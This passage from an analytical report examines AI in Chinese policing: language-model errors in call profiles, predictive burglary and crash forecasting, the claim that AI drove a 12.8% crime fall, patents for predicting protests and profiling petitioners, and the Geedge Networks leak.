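There is no published error rate for any of these Chinese systems. The closest evidence comes from other countries and from somewhat different tasks.

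*Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean study, tested versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions based on official police manuals. An AI judge and police experts rated the answers from one to five. Answers taken from the manuals averaged 3.88, compared with 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4. The models' answers were nearly as readable as the manuals but much less factual, so an officer in a hurry could miss the errors.

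The models did worst on emergency calls, with an average of 2.37. That average covers only three questions, and even the manual's answers scored 3.33 on them. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and had no access to the manuals. They had to advise officers on procedure, whereas a model in the Shanghai system mostly has to check whether a text fits a definition, which is probably easier. The study is more relevant to another part of the Shanghai plan, an assistant that answers officers' questions about law and procedure. The police want it to look up passages in a document library before answering, which should prevent many of the mistakes that Lee and colleagues found.

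*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 risks of using language models in police work in England and Wales. Some of these risks have already caused problems. In Hertfordshire, a trial tool that turned interviews into witness statements wrote that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing intelligence on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and Copilot produced false information about a match against West Ham. That information was part of the intelligence behind a decision to ban the fans from a game in 2025.

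An invented detail like this could be serious in a risk profile. If the model added that Chen "has access to tools", a reasonable guess about a plasterer, a district officer might read it as a report of a weapon. Omissions matter too. Calder and colleagues warn that safety filters can remove swearing from a transcript or summary. That might make an angry caller sound calm, or remove the words that showed a threat was only bluster. They also expect trouble with dialect, slang and people who speak a second language.

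Mistakes can build up when one program works on the output of another, and Shanghai's system has at least five steps before the report reaches an officer. For illustration, if each of five steps handled 95% of cases correctly and the mistakes were independent, about 23% of reports would contain an error (1 − 0.95⁵). Later steps may correct some of these errors, but they can also hide them, for example by turning a garbled transcript into a neat summary.

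### Which safeguards would help

Linking every statement in a profile to the part of the recording that supports it would be the most useful protection against invented details. An officer who reads that Chen made a threat could then listen to ten seconds of audio and hear his tone of voice. Calder and colleagues similarly ask why police tools cannot present relevant information in its original form instead of having a model rewrite it. Shanghai's plan to have district officers check the reports will work much better if the officers can hear the call.

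Somebody has to read a random sample of unlabelled calls to find the ones the model wrongly ignored, because officers who check only the people on the list will never see them. Testers could look for bias by giving the model the same call twice, changing only Chen's home province or accent, and seeing whether the labels change. They should also repeat each test, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. These tests require the police to record which version of the model and which prompt produced each label. Calder and colleagues expect problems in court when police can't reconstruct how a tool was set up. Any correction for someone on a Shanghai list would also start from the same records.

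These measures would make the reports describe the calls more accurately, but they wouldn't show whether people with high scores are more dangerous than anyone else. That would take the same kind of test as for cameras that are supposed to read intentions, but here the police could run it on old data. They could score only the calls from before a certain date, then check the next year's records for everybody in those calls. They would have to allow for attacks that officers stepped in and prevented. They should also compare the result with a simple list of the people who had called most often.

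## Can street crime and traffic accidents be forecast?

Crimes and crashes cluster in the same places year after year, so software can predict roughly where they will happen, and do so much better than chance. Predicting the exact street and day is far harder, and language models have so far improved such forecasts only modestly. Chinese police recorded 12.8% fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024. A state magazine gives AI much of the credit for the country's safety, but the published figures don't show whether AI made any difference.

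### From past burglaries to tomorrow's map

Forecasting software divides a city into cells, such as squares 150 metres across, and counts the past burglaries in each cell for every day or police shift. It combines the counts with other information, such as the weather, traffic and time of day, and calculates the probability of a burglary in each cell. The police then send patrols to the cells with the highest probabilities. In symbols:

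p(i, t+1) = f(Y(t), Y(t−1), …, Y(t−H+1), W(t+1), V(i, t), C(t+1))

- p(i, t+1) is the probability of at least one burglary in cell i during the next period, t+1.
- Y(t) is the list of burglary counts for all cells in period t, and H is the number of past periods the model uses.
- W(t+1) is the weather forecast for the next period.
- V(i, t) is the latest traffic in cell i.
- C(t+1) is the time of day, the day of the week and any public holiday.
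- f is the model, whose internal numbers engineers adjust until its forecasts fit past records.

*Urban Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes traffic forecasting as a function that predicts future measurements for each region from past ones.

The function can be quite simple. PredPol, the American program that marked boxes on a map, treated crimes like earthquakes, which set off aftershocks nearby. A burglar who has found an easy way into one flat may come back for the one next door. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give PredPol's formula for the crime rate λ in area r at time t:

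λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's usual crime rate, and the sum covers every past crime in the area, each at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an area usually has one burglary every 200 days (μᵣ = 0.005 a day), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. One day after a burglary, the rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.018 higher than usual. The probability of another burglary that day is about 2.3%, compared with the usual 0.5%. After a month, the extra risk is down to about 0.1 percentage points.

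### Ten times better than chance

Suppose a city has 10,000 cells and 50 burglaries a day. The software flags 200 cells, or 2% of the city, and ten of the burglaries, or 20%, happen in them. The prediction accuracy index (PAI) compares the two percentages:

PAI = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

n is the number of burglaries in the flagged cells and N the number in the whole city. a is the flagged area and A the whole area.

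PAI = (10 / 50) ÷ (200 / 10,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10

The forecast catches ten times as many burglaries as flagging 200 cells at random, which would catch one a day on average. But at least 190 of the 200 flagged cells, or 95%, have no burglary that day, so an officer who spends a shift in one will probably see none. The other 40 burglaries happen in cells the software didn't flag.

A supplier can also get a higher PAI by flagging a smaller area. If the 20 riskiest of 10,000 cells contain three of the 50 burglaries, the PAI is (3 / 50) ÷ (20 / 10,000) = 30, but the other 47 burglaries happen outside the flagged cells. Two programs should therefore flag areas of the same size when their PAIs are compared.

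The gain over a plain map of last year's burglaries, which an officer could make with a spreadsheet, may be much smaller. If 200 cells chosen from that map contain nine burglaries a day, the map's PAI is 9, and the software's 200 cells contain only one more burglary a day.

### What language models add

Older forecasting programs need tables of numbers, but police write much of what they know in prose. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Chinese language model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained to turn police posts on the social network Weibo into records with 15 fields, including the type of case, the method and the number of deaths. The model was 98% accurate at recognising whether anyone had died and gave the exact number of deaths 95% of the time. This only prepares data for a forecast,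 but it may be the most dependable contribution a language model can make, because anyone can check a field against the original post.

Language models may also help in places with no crime records to learn from. In *LLMODE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a smaller network that converts crime histories into a form the language model can use. They gave the system 96 days of robbery and burglary records from New York and had it predict the next 48 days. In areas it had trained on, its average error for robbery was 0.3050, practically the same as the best older model's 0.3052. In 80 areas it had not trained on, its average error for the two crimes was 7.1% lower than the best competing model's. Its error was 18.4% lower on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

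Those areas were still in New York, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work in another city. Adding a language model also doesn't guarantee a better forecast. UrbanGPT, an earlier system built on one, had nearly five times LLMODE's average error in the unseen areas and did worse there than most of the models without a language model.

General-purpose models can estimate crime without local training. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), researchers gave three of them, including GPT-5.4, lists of the shops and other places in each area. Adding data on how people move around the city improved the crime estimates in some tests and worsened them in others. The researchers suggest that recorded crime depends partly on how each city reports it.

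The third possible benefit is a written explanation. *CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used language models to play criminals in simulations of four American cities. The prompt describes the possible victims, any police nearby and how safe the street looks in photographs. The model then decides whether the character commits a crime and writes a reason.

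The researchers tested whether the areas with the most simulated crime matched the real hotspots, the fifth of areas with the most real crime. In Chicago the simulation found 52% of these hotspots, against 42% for the best older method. In New York it found 38%, against 33%. A language model ten times as large did no better in Chicago. When the researchers removed all information about the surroundings, the Chicago figure fell to 39%, below the best older method, so the result depended heavily on local data.

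Zeng and colleagues did not compare the simulation with the most obvious alternative, a plain map of earlier crimes. About half of Chicago's crimes happen in a fifth of its areas, and if those areas stay much the same from year to year, last year's map might well predict more than 52% of them. The written reasons are also of limited use for explaining real crimes, because they describe the choices of imaginary burglars. A real burglar may have chosen the same house because he used to live there, not because "the street was dark and nobody was around".

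### Forecasts for Chinese cities

Crime forecasts are hard to test in China because little crime data is public. Shen and colleagues found only one recent study with the place and time of individual crimes, and it took these details from court judgments. Updates to the public database of judgments have since slowed, and the database leaves out minor offences that never reach a court.

Police announcements are not detailed enough to use instead. Shen and colleagues searched 3,969 official Weibo accounts and collected 27,822 posts from 2019 and 2020, but only 4,933 contained complete details of a case. Their records give locations only by province and city, which is far too coarse for a map with 10,000 cells. Police forces have much better records, so they could test their forecasts privately, but outsiders have no way to check the results.

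*MoRAX* (2026) estimated crime levels in different parts of Shanghai and Guangzhou using models that describe places partly by how people move through them. A model trained on five other Chinese cities explained 62% of the variation in crime across Shanghai, and a model trained on New York and Chicago explained 63%. In Guangzhou the figures were 73% and 74%. AlphaEarth, Google's model for describing places from satellite data, explained 55% in Shanghai and 67% in Guangzhou without this training.

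AlphaEarth doesn't estimate crime by itself, so the researchers probably fitted the last step to local crime figures in each case. If so, the models applied what they had learned about cities in general but still relied on Chinese crime data. The results also concern which districts have more crime rather than what will happen tomorrow, and a local officer probably knows those districts already.

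### Which roads are dangerous?

The same formula works if Y counts crashes instead of burglaries. Crashes are in some ways easier to forecast, because a badly designed junction stays in the same place, while burglars can move to another street when a patrol car arrives.

*ALCo-FM* (Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath, 2025) divides 15 American cities into hexagonal cells and trains a model to forecast the accident risk in each one. The model can be adapted to new cities with a small amount of local data. The paper reports an accuracy of 94% and better results than more than 20 other models. But if only 6% of cells had an accident, a program that always predicted "no accident" would also be 94% accurate. The model also scored 0.92 on F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of accidents found. That is very high for a rare event, so probably either accidents were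 more common in the test data than they usually are, or the score includes the easy cells without accidents.

Police also have to decide what they mean by a dangerous road. In *From Street Views to Urban Science* (2025), researchers used language models that can read images to estimate the risk on stretches of road in Manhattan from street photographs. They adjusted the number of crashes for traffic and length. The usual formula, per million vehicle-kilometres, is:

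Crash rate = (crashes per year × 1,000,000) ÷ (365 × vehicles per day × length in km)

A one-kilometre avenue with 12 crashes a year and 40,000 vehicles a day has a rate of 0.8 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres. A half-kilometre lane with four crashes a year and 4,000 vehicles a day has a rate of 5.5. The avenue is the better place to station an ambulance because it has three times as many crashes, but drivers face a much higher risk per kilometre on the lane, which may need a new layout.

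"Crash prediction" can also mean predicting what a crash will be like, assuming one happens. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 to predict the number of injuries, the severity and the type of a crash from a written description. This could help officials work out which conditions make crashes worse, but it doesn't predict where or when crashes will happen.

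Predicting a particular collision from video is a different task from these, and the model that Zhao, Zou and colleagues trained for it predicts at most two seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres in that time. A driver who takes one second to react travels about 14 metres before braking, and needs about another 14 to stop on a dry road. Two seconds is just enough if the warning reaches the driver instantly, as it could from a system inside the car. Police watching a roadside camera could only call an ambulance sooner. An alert about erratic driving would give them more time, but only if the erratic driving began well before the crash.

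### What Shanghai's traffic police want

Shanghai's traffic police want accident forecasts so that they can issue warnings and take precautions on roads with many crashes, according to their requirements for a 2026 upgrade. They want a language model to find accident hotspots in their combined data, predict trends and write reports. They also want to identify high-risk vehicles, drivers and transport companies, much as other departments want to score individuals.

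The requirements for accident prediction do not specify how far ahead the software should forecast, how long a stretch of road each forecast should cover, or how accurate it should be, so a report that predicted more crashes on elevated roads in wet weather might meet them.

The police describe their plans for congestion in far more detail. Software would detect queues that block a junction in camera footage, and engineers would label about 20,000 pictures to train it. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters would then suggest changes such as making a green light ten seconds longer. A scoring program would rate each suggestion by how closely it matched what officers at the junction had actually done, and engineers would train the model on the highest-rated suggestions. This should teach the model to imitate experienced officers, but a high score wouldn't show that its suggestions were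 better than their decisions. The police could still find out within minutes whether a change had worked by checking whether the queue cleared, whereas a forecast of rare crashes may take months to test.

One of the most specific safety measures is a check for fake lorry inspections, which requires no forecast. Every day, the software would list the lorries that had passed their inspection the day before, then search for their number plates in camera records from the day of the inspection and the days on either side. If no camera in the city had recorded a lorry, it probably never went to the test station, and somebody may have presented another vehicle in its place. Taking an unsafe lorry off the road could prevent a crash, even though nobody knows where it would have happened.

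### Do predictive patrols reduce crime?

A forecast prevents a crime only if the police act on it effectively. The best evidence comes from controlled trials outside China, all conducted before the current language models existed.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the earthquake method in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The boxes chosen by the software contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols based on the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on the analysts' choices had no significant effect. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

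Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020) ran another trial in Philadelphia, with three predicted crime areas for each shift. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first group, officers were told about the predicted areas at roll call. In the second, a marked car patrolled those areas, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The fourth group policed as usual. The trial covered property crime for three months and violent crime for another three.

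Property crime in the predicted areas fell by about 31% when police patrolled them in marked cars, a drop that CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programmes, classes as statistically significant. It found no significant difference from ordinary policing when officers patrolled in unmarked cars or were only told at roll call where crime was likely.

Ratcliffe and colleagues thought the reduction was probably too small to affect crime across a district or the city. The predicted areas had so few crimes that real effects were hard to detect, and some results showed increases in violent crime. The trial compared patrols in predicted areas with ordinary policing, so it did not test whether marked cars would have worked just as well in areas chosen from a map of the previous year's crime.

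No comparable trial from a Chinese city seems to have been published. A large police force could run one quite cheaply by randomly choosing which districts use the software each week.

### How patrols create records that justify more patrols

Crime records show where police and residents noticed crimes, which is not quite the same as where crimes happened. If officers patrol places with many recorded crimes and record more there, the new records can seem to confirm the forecast.

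Ensign and colleagues proved this with a simple model of one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. A bag holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball as the day's forecast, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

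Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A fair division would send the officer to B on about 52% of days. But if recorded crimes determine where the officer goes next, B's record grows slightly faster, which brings more visits to B and so more recorded crimes there. In the long run, virtually all the visits go to B, and crime in A goes unrecorded even though it is almost as common as in B.

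Reports from residents weaken this loop, because people in A can call the police even when no officer is there. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for A's long-run share of the visits, x:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ)

λ is A's true share of crime, here 10 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.476. κ is the total weight of residents' reports divided by the weighted difference between the crimes officers discover in B and in A. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries get equal weight, κ = (0.5 × 0.21) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 21. The formula then gives these results:

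| Weight of residents' reports | A's share of visits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The loop should therefore be weak for burglary, which victims usually discover, and strong for drugs or illegal gambling, which police mostly find by looking. New cameras could have the same effect as patrols. If a district gets more cameras, its police will record more incidents, and a forecast trained on those records may recommend even more cameras there.

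Reports from residents can be misleading too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police, whatever the real crime rate. A migrant worker in a Chinese city who worries about his residence papers might also choose not to report a theft.

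Going back to simple maps wouldn't solve the problem. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found the same loop in ordinary hotspot policing. Predictive software was more accurate and, on average, less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier American studies had suggested. A police force therefore can't assume that a result from another city applies to its own. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to crimes officers discover in places they visit often.

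### Did AI cut crime by 12.8%?

The police ministry announced the 12.8% fall in January 2026. Yang (2026) reports in *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year* that the number of criminal cases was the lowest since the turn of the century. Serious violent crime fell by 4.7%, abductions by 40.7%, and theft, robbery, fraud and similar offences by 21.2%. Ji opens the *Beijing Review* article on AI and safety with the 12.8% figure and calls AI "a main driver" of the country's growing safety, but makes no comparison that would support this.

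Crime fell more slowly as the new systems spread, so the timing doesn't support the claim. Xinhua's *China sees 25.7-pct drop in criminal cases in 2024* (2025) reports a fall twice as large a year earlier, when manufacturers were only beginning to release the products Olcott describes. For every 100 cases in 2023, there were about 74 in 2024 and about 65 in 2025. The slowdown doesn't show that the systems failed, since the easiest reductions may have come first.

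A campaign against fraud could explain part of the fall. Police solved 258,000 cases of telephone and online fraud in 2025, many linked to Myanmar, according to Xinhua's *China records 12.8% drip in criminal cases* (2026). Closing a scam centre across the border could prevent thousands of cases without any new street cameras in China.

Crime also fell in places that were not part of China's upgrade. In the United States, violent crime fell by 9.7% and robbery by 18.5% in 2025, according to Axios' *FBI: 2025 had biggest violent-crime drop in 90 years* (2026). The Hong Kong government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025* reports that overall crime fell by 5.9% and violent crime by 15.9% in 2025, the year before the city's camera network gained its AI functions. Definitions of crime differ too much to rank these places, but the figures show that crime can fall sharply without the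 systems Ji praises.

The fall in China may partly reflect a change in recording, because police decide which complaints become criminal cases. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026) reports that arrests fell by 11.7% and prosecutions by 13.9% in 2025, which offers some support for a real decline. But prosecutors mostly handle cases that police bring them, so their figures would also fall if police opened fewer cases.

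To credit AI, researchers would have to compare cities that installed it with similar cities that hadn't yet done so. Suppose cases in the first group fell from 500 to 430 per 100,000 residents, and in the second from 500 to 440. The estimated effect is:

(430 − 500) − (440 − 500) = −10

AI would then account for a fall of ten cases per 100,000, and the other 60 would have disappeared anyway. This comparison works only if crime was changing at the same rate in both groups before the installation. The ministry could make it much stronger by drawing lots to decide which cities upgrade first. Researchers should also use victim surveys or hospital records of assaults, because police chiefs have some control over the number of recorded cases and may want to show that an expensive system works.

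Fraud warnings would be a good place to start, since fraud is common and the software contacts people before they lose money. The ministry could delay some randomly chosen lower-risk warnings by a day and count how many people in each group transferred money to a scammer.

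## Can protests be predicted?

Protests are harder to forecast than burglaries or crashes. They are rarer in any one place, the people planning them may hide their plans, and a single piece of news can set one off. Suppose a factory hasn't paid its workers for three months. The police could watch the gate and raise an alarm when a crowd starts to form, which software can already do, though with many false alarms. They could use complaints and online talk to estimate how likely a strike is next week. Researchers abroad have forecast unrest with modest success. Or the police could try to identify the organiser in advance, but no Chinese company or police force seems to have published evidence that it can do this.

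### The crowd at the factory gate

In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy, which belongs to the provincial government, proposed a way to detect an abnormal build-up of people before it becomes a mass incident. According to China Media Project, the academy's patent describes an AI model that would combine data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, and warn the police of a "potential mass incident" as soon as one starts to develop. If the system missed an incident, it would review the video and sound recordings to improve its detection.

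At the factory, the sensors might pick up shouting while the cameras count the people at the gate, as other crowd alarms do. An official report might mention the unpaid wages. None of this means much by itself, since hundreds of workers leave at the end of every shift and some of them are noisy. The combination is more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that one gathering in 1,000 at the gate turns into a protest. Suppose also that shouting is ten times as likely in a gathering that does so as in one that doesn't, and that the same is true of a recent wage complaint. If the two clues are independent, then:

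Odds of a protest = (1 ÷ 999) × 10 × 10 ≈ 0.1

Probability = 0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9%

The two clues together raise the probability from 0.1% to 9%. That is a good reason to send an officer to look, but 10 out of 11 such alarms would still be false. The wage complaint also stays on file for months, so the police can't use it to work out which day to expect trouble.

The retraining step has a weakness because missed protests are much easier to recognise than false alarms. If the police have already sent everybody home, they can't easily tell whether a protest would have happened. A system that learns only from the protests it missed will tend to become more sensitive and raise more false alarms, unless someone also teaches it which crowds were harmless.

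Police researchers had similar ideas before the current language models. *Early warning method and system for crowd gathering in public areas* (2022), a patent from Chinese People's Public Security University, bases its warnings on the calculated probability of a risk. A summary of the patent lists "high prediction accuracy" among its benefits and presents the method as a way to improve public safety. Like other crowd alarms, it could also be used by police against demonstrations.

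### Seven days indoors

Other patents describe software meant to look for trouble before anyone gathers. One, from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, is about petitioners, people who ask the authorities to put right a wrong done by an official or another citizen. Many petition for years without success, and some become desperate.

The Chongqing system would put sensors and cameras in the places where petitioners meet officials. It would warn the police when noise levels and facial recognition software suggested strong emotion. It would also use what the patent calls "Life Observations". According to China Media Project, the system would treat petitioners as high risk if they:

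- had posted inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
- had gone without steady work for over a year
- had no social security
- were homeless
- had reportedly not left home for seven days or more.

Meeting any one of these criteria seems to be enough to count as high risk. For example, a woman who lost her job because she kept travelling to the provincial capital to complain about the demolition of her house would count as high risk after a year, partly because her petition had taken so long. So would someone who stayed in bed for a week with flu, even though they would not be attending a protest. Such criteria could help a social worker find people who are isolated or short of money, but they are poor evidence that someone will cause a disturbance.

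An August 2025 patent from Guizhou Normal University describes a system that would predict "social governance incidents" from reports of a person's "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences". These criteria are much vaguer than whether somebody has a job, which an official can check. The system would also consider criminal records, drug use, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. The patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect data on negative cultural influences. Two officials could easily disagree about whether a teenager's favourite singer counted as one, and the same teenager would then get two different scores. China Media Project also points out that family relationships may be tense because a parent or spouse is abusive, and that it is unclear how the system would allow for this.

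The Guizhou researchers suggested using OpenAI's GPT models as the system's "core reasoning tool". OpenAI has barred individual users in China since 2024, but businesses there can still use its models through Microsoft's Azure service. A private company in Shenzhen proposed using a model from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download, to find "negative sentiment" on social media. The company listed natural disasters and city infrastructure as the main uses. China Media Project thinks Chinese models are more likely to be chosen, partly because sending such information to a foreign model could leak it.

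Several other patents in its collection combine personal or neighbourhood data for the same general purpose:

| Applicant and date | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jieyun Software, January 2025 | Video and audio from the authorities | Find negative words and trends in disputes |
| Sichuan University, March 2025 | Video, social media and sensors | Warn grid workers of incidents in real time |
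| Henan Songshan Laboratory, April 2025 | Social media, government records and video | Track "focus groups", including migrant workers and parolees |
| Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom, June 2025 | Mobile phone locations | Predict residents' behaviour and forecast social risks |

A patent does not prove that anyone has built the system, let alone that it works or that police use it. Patent examiners mainly consider whether an idea is new and inventive, and they don't test whether it works in practice. A university may file a patent application because patents count towards its targets. China Media Project leaves open whether the authorities will ever fully deploy these systems.

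However, Chinese local governments do use language models. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments have deployed. CSET, the American centre that translated the report, warns that many of these governments concentrate on detecting and suppressing disturbances early, so such models could strengthen surveillance as well as public services. The list makes it more plausible that a city could install something like the Guizhou system, but it is not evidence that any city has done so.

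### How well can anyone forecast unrest?

The idea of forecasting protests from text also predates today's language models. *Mass disturbance warning method and system applied to short texts*, an earlier patent, proposed a knowledge base of concepts, facts, events and rules that people would maintain with some help from software. A language model could replace much of that work, since it already recognises many ways of complaining about unpaid wages. *The prediction of petition based on Big Data* (2019) instead used online searches to build indices for predicting petitions in China, and examined the role of people's worries about the economy, the environment and public life. Searches may reveal worries that people wouldn't post publicly, but most people who look up their rights never petition.

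One of the most thorough recent tests comes from Bolivia, where protesters often block main roads. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) tried to forecast whether a social conflict would block any of six major routes in the next seven days. They used official road records and 386,884 news articles from 2020 to 2026. For each of 1,762 days, they trained their models only on information available by then and checked the forecasts against the road records.

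Their main model combined the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks with the volume and content of the news. Its next-day forecasts had an AUC of 0.677, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC here measures how well the model ranked roadblock days above other days. At one alarm threshold, the model predicted 78% of the days with roadblocks, and 51% of its warnings were correct.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because roadblocks are so common in Bolivia. They occurred on roughly 40% of days, so a program that gave a warning every single day would catch all of them and be right 40% of the time. Over 100 typical days, the two would compare roughly as follows, along with the same model at a stricter threshold:

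| | Warnings | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed roadblock days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn every day | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Model, normal threshold | 61 | 31 | 30 | 9 |
| Model, strict threshold | 12 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

The researchers chose the normal threshold after seeing which one worked best on the test days, so a real user should expect slightly worse.

They also used the Brier score to measure how good the probabilities were. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a roadblock happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Forecasting 40% every day would score about 0.24. The seasonal pattern alone did slightly worse, at 0.247, and the model that also used news scored 0.220.

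The news helped, but models that used only its content did no better than chance at most forecast lengths, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.51. A simple statistical model that used only the record of earlier roadblocks did better than the combined model at ranking the next day, with an AUC of 0.704. A road that protesters blocked today is likely to stay blocked tomorrow. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti still prefer their combined model because its probabilities were more reliable, especially from the third day onwards.

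Chinese police want to predict protests at individual factories and squares, so a national forecast would help them very little. The Bolivian researchers could not forecast individual roads because more than 90% of the headlines didn't name one. Police have better text, including emergency calls that give an address, so they may be able to make more local forecasts. But protests at any given Chinese factory are far rarer than roadblocks across Bolivia, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

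Forecasting is easier once a wave of protest has begun. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) covers the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Its best model explained nearly 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity, on days excluded from its training data. The most useful predictor was recent, visible state brutality. A police chief who saw such a forecast might send in more officers, but if they beat protesters on camera, the next day's protests could grow. The model doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the start of the uprising, which is what Chinese police would most like to predict.

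People's online posts sometimes show directly that a protest is coming. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite a study of Twitter in Egypt during the Arab Spring, which tested several possible warning signs, including the general amount of political talk. Only a rise in posts that openly anticipated protests proved useful. Organisers in China have good reason to avoid such posts, and police who search for general discontent would be relying on the kind of sign that did not help predict protests in Egypt.

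General-purpose language models have not done especially well at a related task. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could predict if armed conflict in a country would escalate, ease, continue or be absent over the next month. In five sets of results, it chose the right answer between 17% and 75% of the time. Adding outside information to the prompt didn't improve any of the five, and made four worse. When the researchers instead worked out the trend from GPT-4's estimates of the number of deaths, without the extra information, the trend was right 46% to 83% of the time. Current models may well do better, and predicting wars is different from predicting strikes, but a fluent explanation of why tension is rising doesn't remove the need to check a model's past forecasts.

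### The Geedge files

Software that tries to identify likely dissenters needs far more personal data than software that forecasts unrest. The best evidence of such an attempt comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Geedge's equipment can monitor internet traffic, and the company has exported it to countries including Pakistan and Myanmar. In September 2025, a huge collection of the company's internal files appeared online.

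*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams, which Benson and Goldstein analysed with colleagues at Vanderbilt University. The teams were exploring how large language models could combine people's location histories, social ties, browsing and other intercepted data, and they discussed linking physical movements to online activity in real time. They aimed to profile people the company called "harmful" and to anticipate what they might do next, and with whom. The New York Times covered the research five days after Olcott's article appeared, in *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026). According to Tibetan Review's summary of that story, Geedge was working with MESA Lab, its government-supported research arm.

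At the factory, such a system might detect that one worker's phone had been near the local labour office three times, that he had recently called 40 colleagues, and that he was reading about a strike in another city. A language model could describe him from these records as organising a protest, although they would also fit a man who was helping his colleagues fill in forms.

Geedge's researchers mention "GPU limitations" in the files from 2024, the latest year in the leak, referring to the chips used to train and run large models. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful GPUs to China in October 2022. In October 2023 it also restricted the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had since designed for the Chinese market. Geedge had some A800s and looked for ways to get more out of them, such as training an existing model further in two stages. It also moved towards an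 older technique, the knowledge graph.

A knowledge graph is a stored network of facts, such as "Li phoned Zhao" and "Zhao led a strike in 2023". It needs much less computing power than a large language model, and an officer can see why two people are connected. But it only records what Li has done and whom he knows, and somebody still has to decide whether this makes him a threat. The number of people linked to Zhao also grows quickly with each step. If everyone in the network had phoned 100 people and no two people shared a contact, 10,000 people would be exactly two calls away from him, and most of them would never have heard of the strike.

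Benson and Goldstein argue that the chip shortage slowed Geedge down and that the United States should therefore tighten its export controls, which it has since relaxed for some advanced chips. The timing fits their argument, since the change of method came after the researchers complained about GPUs. But this isn't conclusive, because a company might also choose a knowledge graph because it is cheaper to run or because its language model kept making things up. The files end before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they don't show what Geedge can do now. Benson and Goldstein expect Beijing to find ways round the shortage, and see export controls as a way to buy time.

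They also acknowledge that the accuracy of these systems is unclear and may be lower than their designers hope. Nothing they describe from the files shows that Geedge predicted what a particular person would do and then checked whether it happened. Rare events would also cause the same problem here as with camera alerts. If 1,000 of a city's ten million people were going to organise a protest, software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly.

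### Does police AI reduce protest?

The police may be able to prevent protests without predicting them. The strongest evidence that AI helps the Chinese state control unrest is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition. It combines nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition companies. The reports came from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news articles around the world.

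The researchers first checked whether unrest led to purchases of police AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. One likely reason is that local officials' careers depend on preventing or ending unrest, according to *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, an account of this research by the American think tank CSIS.

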